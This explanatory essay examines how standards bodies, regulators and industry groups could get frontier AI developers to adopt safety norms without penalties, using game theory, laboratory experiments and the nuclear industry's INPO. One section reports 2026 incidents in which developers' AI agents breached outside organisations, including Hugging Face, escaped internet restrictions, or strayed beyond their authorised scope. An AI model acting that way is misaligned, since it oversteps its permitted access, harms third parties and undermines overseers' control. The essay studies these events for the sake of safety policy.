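# How standards bodies and regulators can coordinate frontier AI developers on safety norms without binding enforcement

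## The coordination problem among frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. Nobody knows whether a new model has such abilities until someone tests it, so developers have to pay for safety practices on many models that turn out to be harmless.

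Many safety practices at frontier AI developers began as company promises rather than legal duties. A standards body or regulator without the power to punish can still publish norms, which are practices it expects developers to follow whether or not a law requires them. Whether publishing norms helps depends on why companies hold back from these practices.

### The developers and the practices

There is no official list of frontier developers, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a reasonable substitute. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France. It chose them by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026, their continued investment and their region. It kept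 DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time, so the list is somewhat wider than the strict definition.

The nine companies received widely different safety grades. Anthropic got the highest, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are based mostly on public documents and on the companies' own answers, which the institute could not verify, so they are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Still, a norm that suits the three leaders may be very hard for the other six to meet.

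Four practices are at issue. The first is pre-deployment testing, in which the developer or an outside expert tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. Testing delays the release of a finished model, which earns nothing from customers in the meantime, and outside testing also requires giving outsiders access to an unreleased product. The second is release conditions, which tie the launch to the test results. Anderljung and colleagues describe options ranging from unrestricted release to release with added safeguards to no release at all. Every option except unrestricted release means lost sales.

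Incident reporting means telling a government, and sometimes competitors, when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. The company mainly risks damage to its reputation and legal exposure. In an outside audit, an independent party checks the company's own account of its risks, and the main concern is secrecy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risk, provides for public risk reports and aims for outside review of them, but Anthropic redacts details of its training methods and the organisations it works with.

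These costs fall on the company that adopts the practice, while most of the benefit goes to others. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the resulting safety as a public good that companies will predictably undersupply, because a company that slows development, narrows a release or keeps staff on standby for emergencies pays for safety that its rivals benefit from without paying. The paper is mainly about preparing for accidents, but its argument applies fairly well to testing and release.

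### Why a company may hold back alone

In early April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of them across virtually every major operating system and browser, with some runs costing under 50 dollars. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* recounts that Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of trusted organisations. Anthropic therefore gave up the income from a general release.

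Suppose a second developer has a model of about the same ability. If it also restricts access, neither company loses customers to the other, and software makers gain time to repair the flaws. If it sells to anyone, attackers get the capability anyway, and Anthropic has given up its sales for very little safety. Both companies might prefer that both restrict access, but each has a reason to release if it doubts the other will hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would do better to release whatever its rival did, so announcing good practice would do much less to change its behavior.

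Anthropic restricted Mythos without waiting for a common rule, so the coordination problem does not always prevent restraint. But a company presumably loses less by holding back while no competitor can sell the same thing. Developers' general promises about what they will do when a competitor may be close behind are more revealing.

The trend is towards safety commitments that depend on what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to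 following the recommendations alone. Its reason is a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has also added commitments that apply only where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

OpenAI had written a similar exception a year earlier. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the exception when it appeared.

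"Our rivals would not stop" is a convenient explanation for any company that loosens a promise, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found a retreat from pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and called it a "moving goalpost". According to Mengesha, companies also have a motive unrelated to doubt about rivals, since vague commitments preserve their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. A company with this motive will resist a clear norm even if every other company accepts it.

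Even if the conditional promises are sincere, they are worth little until someone settles what "comparable safeguards" are and who has them. The calls for a slowdown that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive made in the first half of 2026 have the same gap. As the Future of Life Institute points out, each depended on several companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which cooperation collapsed once players were uncertain where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Developers who disagree about which test result counts as dangerous are in a similar position, although AI companies differ from players in a laboratory. These questions should be settled by a body that developers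 and governments recognise as the publisher of the norms.

### Three kinds of body

The best-known formal standards organisation is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private institution whose members are national standards bodies. ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. A standard starts as a proposal from a member. If the members approve it, experts draft a text, the committee circulates it for comment and revises it, and national delegations vote, with one vote each. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do comparable work, including writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

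The procedure aims at consensus, which takes time. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that the joint committee responds to members' proposals rather than setting its own agenda, that most finished standards are behind a paywall, and that committees typically revise a standard every five years. Anthropic, by comparison, issued six versions of its own policy between September 2023 and April 2026. Fort also found that standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology and AI in general, and much less on the dangers particular to frontier models. The subject has moved on since 2024, but a five-year cycle poorly suits a field in which companies rewrite their own rules about twice a year.

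ISO cannot make anyone follow a standard, though a legislature can by referring to it in a law, and a customer can by writing it into a contract. ISO itself offers legitimacy. Many countries take part in writing its standards, so a company that follows one need not feel that it is following a competitor's internal rules.

**Government agencies and institutes.** An agency can write guidance faster because its own staff draft the text and it can publish without every interested party's agreement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework this way, with public comment. Since 2023, several governments have also founded AI safety institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US body now called CAISI, with technical staff who can test models themselves. Fort argues that these institutes are suited to setting standards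 because they have both expertise and government standing.

An agency's power to compel developers depends on its statute. A testing institute without a statute needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model. Other parts of the same government may have much stronger powers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its public release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department acted under an export-control directive that cited national security. California took a middle course with SB 53. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies have the power to verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach in detail.

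Companies can also write norms among themselves through industry bodies. Their engineers know the systems best, and a small group can agree on a text in weeks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices. An industry body can bind its members only as far as they have agreed to it, usually by contract, and its last resort is to expel them. It has no power over companies that never joined. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on, and an agreement to delay products can look much like a cartel whatever its purpose. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes those companies' plan for a standards authority without government oversight, which deserves a close look because members who write their own rules are tempted to write easy ones.

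### Standard, guideline, code of practice, pledge

People use these terms loosely. Fort complains that it is often unclear what writers on AI mean by "standards", and the Future of Life Institute describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as "non-binding guidelines". The distinctions still matter because they affect whether anyone can tell that a company has broken a commitment.

A standard, in the strict sense, is a text that a recognised body has adopted by a set procedure, usually with requirements precise enough for a third party to check. Some ISO documents only give guidance, so the name alone does not guarantee this. A guideline gives advice on how to reach a goal but leaves the method to the reader, so it contains no definite requirements to check against. A code of practice collects measures for a particular group of companies to sign or adopt, often in connection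 with a law. Companies sign the EU code voluntarily, for instance, but they do so to show that they meet binding obligations under the AI Act. A pledge is a public promise that a company makes, alone or with others, and can usually rewrite.

A norm on outside testing could be written as a standard, a guideline, a code or a pledge. A standard might require developers to give testers a stated level of access for a stated number of days, and require testers to report in a fixed format. A guideline would advise developers to consider independent testers where the risk is high. A code would commit signatories to bring in testers or explain to the regulator why they had not. A pledge might say "We will work with external experts before major releases", which a company could fulfil with a single phone call. Precise norms are easier to check, but they take longer to write and go out of date sooner,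 so the strictest form may not always be the best one to start with.

### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, much of this discussion concerned possible harms. Then developers' agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, began to access outside systems without permission. From 11 to 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI halted further work on its most capable models after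 an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. By the end of that month, it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

The companies and the US government moved quickly afterwards. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The follow-up meeting on 3 December had the clearest link to the incidents. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories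 agreed that by the end of the year they would hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways".

### What a published norm would have to change

Such texts can get too much credit for changes in company behavior. A company that has just had a break-out by its own agents will probably tighten its controls whether or not it signs anything, and a norm that appears a few weeks later may only record what the company already does. The texts can also get too little credit, since companies sometimes change course early because they expect a norm. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Earlier pledges, the new laws and the companies' own plans could each explain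 this, and a count of published frameworks can't separate their effects.

Each case requires establishing whether the published norm changed what companies did or recorded what they already did. Better evidence of change would be a company that took on a new burden after the norm appeared and before any law required it, and kept to it when a rival did not. A norm that only records common practice can still be useful, for instance by showing a newcomer what the leaders do, but it does not solve the problem that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their own policies.

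## How a published norm can change behaviour without penalties

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules that depend on what their competitors do. A norm could therefore change a developer's behaviour by changing what the developer expects its rivals to do, even if nobody punishes it for ignoring the norm. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such expectations form.

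Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had made no arrangement. More than half named Grand Central Station and almost all named noon. Grand Central is no better for a meeting than the Empire State Building, but people picked it because they expected the other person to pick it. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Similarly, when he asked people to call heads or tails and try to match a partner's call, 86 per cent called heads. A third party can also create a focal point. Schelling imagined a department store with a sign suggesting that customers who lose each other meet at the information booth. Separated shoppers would presumably go there, even though they had never agreed to follow the store's suggestions.

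*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) builds a theory of law on these results. McAdams imagines a country with no custom about which side of the road to use. Its government announces that drivers should keep left but never enforces its announcements. Each driver now expects the others to keep left, so keeping left is the safest choice. This holds even if drivers fear no fine and don't think the government wise or legitimate. McAdams does not claim that this effect matters more than sanctions. He also grants that private organisations can create focal points, so the theory covers an industry body as well as a regulator.

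Developers care which safety norm they follow because testing takes time and reduces sales, whereas drivers do not mind which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one. Whether announcing a norm without penalties can change developers' behaviour depends on what each developer stands to gain and lose.

### A game of Test or Rush

Suppose two developers, A and B, have models of similar ability ready for release. Each can Test, which means completing a full set of pre-deployment tests before release, or Rush, which means releasing at once. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below stand for everything a company cares about, including sales, reputation and the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry.

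| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A rushes | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both developers do best when both test. A developer that tests alone loses customers to its rival and gains little safety, so it gets 0. When both test, a developer that switches to Rush gets 3 instead of 4, and when both rush, one that switches to Test gets 0 instead of 2. Game theorists call an outcome where no one can gain by switching alone a Nash equilibrium. This assurance game has two such outcomes in which each developer makes a definite choice, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the developers will reach.

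A's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B testing. Testing gives A 4 if B also tests and 0 if B rushes, or 4p on average. Rushing gives A 3 if B tests and 2 if B also rushes, or 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average. A therefore tests only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to test will rush (2.6 against 2.4), although both companies would prefer to test together.

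The requirement becomes much harder to meet with more companies. Suppose A has four rivals and benefits from testing only if all four test, because one untested model is enough to cause the accident. A needs the chance that all four test to exceed 2/3. If A thinks each rival decides independently and tests with probability p, it puts that chance at p⁴, so p must exceed the fourth root of 2/3, or about 0.90. With the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, each developer would have eight rivals and the figure would be about 0.95.

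Assuming that rivals decide independently is pessimistic, however. If A believes that its four rivals will all react to a norm in the same way, a chance slightly above 2/3 that they follow it is enough for A to follow it too. A norm that addresses every developer at once may therefore help even if it makes no single rival much more likely to test.

### Why the norm has to be public

Suppose developer A initially thinks that developer B is as likely to rush as to test. Testing is then worth 2 to A and rushing 2.5, so A rushes, and B, reasoning the same way, also rushes. A designated body then publishes a recommendation that developers test before release. The payoffs stay the same, but the recommendation singles out the equilibrium in which both test, and each developer knows that the other has read it. If A now puts the probability that B will test at 0.8, testing is worth 3.2 and rushing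 2.8, so A tests. B's estimate of A rises for the same reason, so both test, as each expected.

A confidential recommendation would do much less. If the body writes to each developer privately, A may receive a letter but see only an even chance that B received one. A thinks B would test with probability 0.9 after a letter and 0.4 without one. The average is 0.65, just under the threshold, so A rushes. B, which also received a letter, makes the same calculation and rushes too, so A's estimate of 0.9 was too high.

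The letters fail because they do not create common knowledge, which requires each developer to know about the recommendation, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on. McAdams takes this definition from the philosopher David Lewis and points out that nobody can work through an infinite series of beliefs. He thinks it is enough for people to hold the first few and have reason to hold the rest. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* suggests that even this may be stricter than necessary. In its experiment, an assurance game, most subjects missed the better outcome without a recommendation, and most reached it with one, whether the recommendation was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge". An unpublished norm, like the US government's testing framework, could therefore still work in principle if each developer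 were fairly sure that the others had read it, but customers and journalists could not spot breaches of it.

McAdams argues that law has advantages over ordinary public messages besides publicity, one of which is that it stands out. Suppose people need a common system of measurement, and many people already recommend each of three systems. One more recommendation changes nothing unless it comes from someone everybody recognises as different from the rest. AI developers already have texts from ISO, NIST, government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. If these recommend different tests, another text will probably do little unless developers already expect each other to follow its publisher. McAdams also describes how officials can gain a reputation for predicting behaviour. When people follow their announcements, the announcements look like good forecasts, so more people follow the next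 ones. A body whose first norm nobody adopts presumably gains a reputation for predicting badly.

A designated body can also help developers who want to test but disagree about how. Suppose developers A and B each have a protocol. If both use A's, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both use B's, the payoffs are reversed. If they use different protocols, they get nothing, because nobody can compare the results. McAdams works through a game with these payoffs. When nothing singles out either option, the players may mix their choices in equilibrium. Each then picks its preferred option two-thirds of the time and gets 2/3 on average. When a third party names one option and both take it, even the player that prefers the other option gets 1. So a developer may gain from a common norm even if a competitor practically wrote it.

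McAdams acknowledges that an announcement won't always change behaviour. If everyone already drives on the right, an unenforced order to drive on the left will probably fail. Drivers follow a line down the middle of a road, but they will ignore it if it leaves one lane too narrow for a car. And where a failed attempt to coordinate would leave people much worse off, they may stick to their safe option whatever the announcement. In Test or Rush the safe option is Rush, which always yields at least 2, while testing can yield 0.

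### When rushing pays whatever the rival does

The payoff for rushing while a rival tests could rise from 3 to 5, perhaps because the company that reaches the market early keeps most of the customers. If the rival tests with probability p, testing still has an average payoff of 4p, while rushing now has an average payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Testing would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer certain that its rival will test prefers to rush, since 5 is more than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A recommendation alone fails here because it only changes what developers expect their rivals to do, and those expectations no longer affect the choice. McAdams agrees that such problems may need sanctions.

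Skipping a test can bring sanctions other than a fine. Customers may move to the tested product, insurers may charge more, and staff may leave. Suppose a developer loses 2 from these reactions whenever others see that it skipped a test its rival ran. If it rushes while its rival tests, it now expects 5 − 2d, where d is the chance that others notice. Testing gives it 4, so it prefers to test when d is above 1/2. Both developers testing is therefore an equilibrium if others are more likely than not to notice a skipped test.

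It is also still an equilibrium for both developers to rush, since neither then skips a test that the other ran. Detection has turned the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which A tests only if p is above 2/(1 + 2d). This threshold is 2/3 again if detection is certain (d = 1), and 0.8 if d is 0.75. A developer therefore has no reason to follow the recommendation without detection, but two developers that fear detection may still both rush if there is no recommendation.

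The larger the loss, the lower the chance of detection, d, needs to be. If the loss were 10 instead of 2, d would only need to be above 1/10. A designated body may not be able to control the loss or d directly, but it can define the test. As long as each company decides for itself what "tested" means, outsiders cannot tell that a company skipped anything, and d is close to zero.

Medieval Iceland had courts for several centuries but no police or sheriffs to carry out their judgments, so the winner's relatives enforced them, by force if necessary. According to McAdams's sources, a judgment made it easier for the winner to rally relatives and for the loser's allies to stay out of the fight. McAdams adds that both sides then expected the winner to fight, so the loser had reason to give way even if he thought the court was wrong. Customers, insurers and investors could similarly press AI developers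 to follow a published testing norm. But an Icelander's relatives had a stake in the dispute, while a company buying a cheap and capable model may not care how its developer tested it.

A norm can also change the payoffs developers expect by giving them new information. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* explains that McAdams's later work treats this as a separate mechanism, in which law signals new information and beliefs. If a body publishes good evidence that a class of models helps attackers, a developer may conclude that rushing was always worth less than it had assumed. This requires the body to know something that developers do not, so a body with its own testers is better placed than a committee that only drafts standards.

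### Promises, and signals that are hard to fake

If expectations are the difficulty, A could promise to test. Such a promise is cheap talk, because A loses nothing by making it, isn't bound by it and gives B nothing to check. Cheap talk works well between two people who only want to meet, because neither has a reason to mislead the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that it should not work in games like Test or Rush, even with the original payoffs, in which a lone rusher gets only 3. A wants B to test whether or not A plans to test. If A rushes, it gets 3 if B tests and 2 if B rushes. If A tests, it gets 4 if B tests and 0 if B rushes. A will therefore promise to test in either case, and B learns nothing from the promise.

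A does not have to be unscrupulous to promise one thing and do another. It would gladly test if it trusted B, and doubt about B is enough to make it break its promise. The economist Joseph Farrell, who discussed this objection as early as 1988, thought it was compelling when a player has already chosen its move before speaking, but less clearly so when the player speaks first and decides afterwards. In the second case, a player that expects others to believe its promise to test has reason to keep it. A developer that has booked a launch date and told its customers has probably decided already.

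Suppose B will test if A convinces it that A will test, and will rush otherwise. If A will keep its word, convincing B raises A's payoff by 2, from the 2 it gets when both rush to 4. If A will rush regardless, convincing B raises its payoff by only 1, from 2 to 3. These payoffs suggest that a signal could answer Aumann's objection by separating the two types of developer, provided that sending it lowers the rusher's payoff by more than 1 and the honest developer's by less than 2.

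A norm of giving an outside tester access to a model some weeks before release burdens developers that rush more than those that do their own testing. Developers that test already have to wait those weeks, so the main added drawback for them is the risk of a leak. A developer that means to rush must either give up its head start or release while the tester is still working, which the tester would notice.

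An audit can show afterwards whether a developer followed a safety norm, provided that the auditor sees the internal records and is free to publish a bad result. If the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and edits the report, a company that rushed its safety work can get a good audit about as easily as an honest one. Disclosures are credible when a false one carries legal risk. An honest company can easily write a statement that names its tests and their dates, but a company that skipped the tests would risk lawsuits or a regulator's penalties by doing the same. A private body can therefore rely on such disclosures only where some law already punishes false statements of that kind.

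Outside access, audits and disclosures mostly prove that a developer ran its tests. The developer's promise about what it will do after a bad result is separate, and Aumann's objection applies to it too. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was one such promise.

### What happened in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran the best-known experiment on what happens when nobody recommends a choice. As Crawford (1991) describes in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only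 10 cents. The game resembles Test or Rush with many developers, where one careless company can worsen the result for everyone.

The students' choices were widely scattered at first, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84 per cent immediately chose the highest effort, and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. After the cost was restored, 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. Rivals may therefore learn little about what a developer will do when testing is expensive from its record of good conduct when testing was cheap. Crawford adds that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in small groups but not in large ones, as the rise in the threshold from 2/3 to 0.90 would suggest.

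Recommendations greatly improve coordination when players have no reason to disagree. McAdams reports that in a two-player game with three equally good equilibria, Van Huyck and colleagues (1992) raised coordination from 40 to 98 per cent just by suggesting one equilibrium. He also reports an experiment by Wilson and Rhodes (1997) in which coordination in groups of four rose from 17.8 to 78.9 per cent when one randomly chosen member could signal a choice to the others. But players who do not care which equilibrium they reach are easy to persuade, and developers do care.

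In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003, published in a journal in 2005), McAdams and Nadler used hawk-dove, also called chicken, a game in which the players' interests conflict. If one player was aggressive and the other passive, the aggressive player won $2 and the passive player won nothing. Two passive players won $1 each, and two aggressive players lost $1 each. Of the 103 students in the study, eight served as leaders and the rest played about nine rounds, never against the same opponent twice. Before each round, most groups received a message favouring one player, and the experimenters told them they were free to ignore it.

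| Source of the message | Share of choices matching the recommended move |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| A spinner that everyone could see was random | 65% |
| A leader picked by lot | 74% |
| A leader picked for a high quiz score | 76% |

For the groups without a message, the table counts the move the experimenters would have recommended. The spinner result is the most remarkable, because nobody could think a spinner knew anything or deserved obedience. The leader with the high quiz score did significantly better than the spinner but not detectably better than the leader picked by lot. So some standing seems to help a designated body, but the experiment gives little reason to think expertise adds much. Even with the most effective message, about a quarter of choices went against the recommendation, which would be far too many in a game where all five developers must test.

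These numbers may understate how much unequal payoffs hinder coordination. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players coordinate well on a prominent label when both earn the same, but often fail when the options pay them even slightly different amounts. This seems to contradict McAdams and Nadler, whose players faced very unequal payoffs. One possible explanation is that a label merely stands out, whereas a message before each round publicly points to one outcome. If so, a developer's framework will not become the industry's norm just by being the most famous, so a standards body or regulator would have to recommend it explicitly.

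McAdams describes another experiment in which players could settle on equal or unequal shares. When an arbiter recommended the same unequal outcome for all six rounds, more than half the players ignored the recommendation and kept to equal shares. When the arbiter took turns, favouring each side in three rounds, all the players eventually followed the recommendations. Other developers might similarly resist a testing norm that always matches the habits of the same one or two leading developers.

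One experiment suggests that a recommendation need not fail in a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams and Nadler report that Tyran and Feld (2002) had groups of three decide whether to contribute to a common pot, in a game where withholding always earned more money. Some groups voted on a deduction for withholding that was too small to change this. Groups that adopted the rule by vote contributed three times as much as groups with no rule or with the same rule imposed from outside. McAdams and Nadler think that some people get satisfaction from returning cooperation, which makes the game an assurance game for them, and that a vote for the rule signals that the voter means to contribute. This satisfaction may influence a company with shareholders less than it influences a student. Still, the result is a reason to let developers vote on a norm before a body publishes it.

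The students in these experiments played for small sums, most of them with strangers and for only an hour or two. Frontier developers are few, know each other well and will deal with each other again at the next release. McAdams called the experimental support for his theory of law indirect and speculative. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, a later study, adds that the theory is exceedingly difficult to test outside the laboratory, partly because real laws usually come with sanctions. Norms for AI developers that carry no penalties might test it more cleanly than most laws do.

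### Which game AI developers are playing

A recommendation is much more likely to work if developers are in an assurance game than if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the type of game as something people can influence. It names five conditions that favour cooperation, each of which corresponds to a number in Test or Rush.

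| Condition | What it means in the original game |
|---|---|
| High trust | A higher chance that the rival tests |
| Shared upside | More than 4 each when both test |
| Low exposure | More than 0 for a developer that tests alone |
| Low advantage | Less than 3 for a developer that rushes alone |
| Shared downside | Less than 2 each when both rush |

Moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Large customers could raise the payoff for a developer that tests alone by buying only tested models. A scandal that damages every AI company, as the break-outs of 2026 may have done, lowers the payoff when both developers rush. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also think mistaken beliefs are part of the problem. Developers may see their interests as more opposed than they are, or focus too much on who is ahead and too little on what everyone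 could lose. A designated body could correct these mistakes without having any power to punish.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues instead that AI development is structurally a prisoner's dilemma, and one harder to escape than the one in nuclear arms control. The paper sets out five conditions: several independent actors, a choice between two options that affects others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever others do, a worse result for all if all defect, and serious obstacles to enforcement. The argument depends mostly on the third condition. Anyone who accepts that a developer always does better by rushing has already accepted the prisoner's dilemma, so the question is whether that is true.

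Dasdan's evidence on that point is fairly weak. In a preliminary paper, Dasdan observes that voluntary pauses have not happened and cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as confirmation. But countries at war are a poor model for companies that share customers, suppliers and regulators. Since the paper appeared, Anthropic has restricted Mythos and OpenAI has paused part of its training, each on its own. Both also had private reasons to be careful, so their actions do not prove that developers are in an assurance game, but they count against the claim that rushing is always the best strategy.

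Mengesha's description of safety as a public good suggests that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, since each company would prefer to leave the cost to others. Developers' own statements do not show whether this is so, because a company that would test if it trusted its rivals and a company that would rush regardless both have reason to publish a promise conditional on what competitors do. The two would behave differently only once they were sure that their rivals were testing, and outsiders have rarely been able to observe a developer in that position.

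Cooperation is easier to sustain when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Suppose two developers each get 4 per round while both test their models. If one skips testing, it gets 5 in that round, but its rival then stops testing too and both get 2 in every later round. Continuing to test is better for a developer that values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Dasdan accepts that repetition can sustain cooperation in theory, but only if players are patient, the game has no known end and everyone can see what the others do, and argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. The objection has some force, because a company that expects the next model to decide the race gives later rounds almost no weight, and rivals cannot respond to shortcuts taken in secret. Outside testing would help reveal those shortcuts, but it would not make companies more patient.

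The law professor Eric Posner complains in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law* that game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much. They are better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour than at showing that it must happen. The same complaint applies to Test or Rush, because changing one payoff from 3 to 5 reverses the conclusion and nobody has measured the real payoff.

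The payoff from rushing alone probably also differs between developers. McAdams mentions a fighter so strong that he gains from every fight, so a rule that calms everyone else has no effect on him. Suppose one of five developers would get 5 from rushing alone and each of the others would get 3. If testing protects people only when all five do it, the other four will expect that developer to rush and will rush as well. Whether all five need to take part depends on the danger. Attackers looking for a model that finds software flaws can use whichever one has the weakest safeguards, so a single holdout undoes much of the benefit of the others' restraint. A developer worried that its own agents will break out of a test can reduce that risk whatever its rivals do. A norm without penalties should therefore be easier to establish for containing agents than for restricting releases.

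## Nuclear plant operators and chemical manufacturers

The US nuclear and chemical industries each wrote their own safety norms after a disaster, though no law required them to. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1988 the main US chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. INPO has a good reputation among people who study self-regulation, while Responsible Care in its early years has a poor one. The reasons for this difference matter for any safety norm that AI developers could ignore without being fined.

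### How INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants

The utilities pay for INPO. It writes performance objectives, which describe good practice in areas such as operations, maintenance and training. About every two years, it sends a team to each plant, made up of its own staff and experienced operators on loan from other utilities, who know where to look for problems in a badly run plant. The team watches people work, interviews them and compares what it saw with the objectives. INPO then takes the findings to the utility's chief executive and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The utility responds with a plan to correct the problems, and the next team checks whether it corrected them.

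INPO shows the grades to the other utilities but does not publish them. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO holds a yearly conference for senior executives, with a closed session in which the chief executives see a ranking from best to worst. The executive at the bottom has to watch this with his peers, who have good reasons to care about his plant.

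One reason is money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, every reactor operator must contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about federal nuclear regulation, writes that the utilities realised only after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

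The utilities also feared for the industry's survival. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 97 cancelled plants and describes a severe loss of public trust after the Three Mile Island accident. Another accident might have closed well-run plants along with the one at fault. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to this predicament. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

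INPO's hardest case in the 1980s was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's evaluators criticised the plant repeatedly, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, bypassed the plant's managers and wrote to the company's leadership that the corporate culture had to change and that its recovery plans fell short. Within months the company's chairman and its president had both announced they were leaving.

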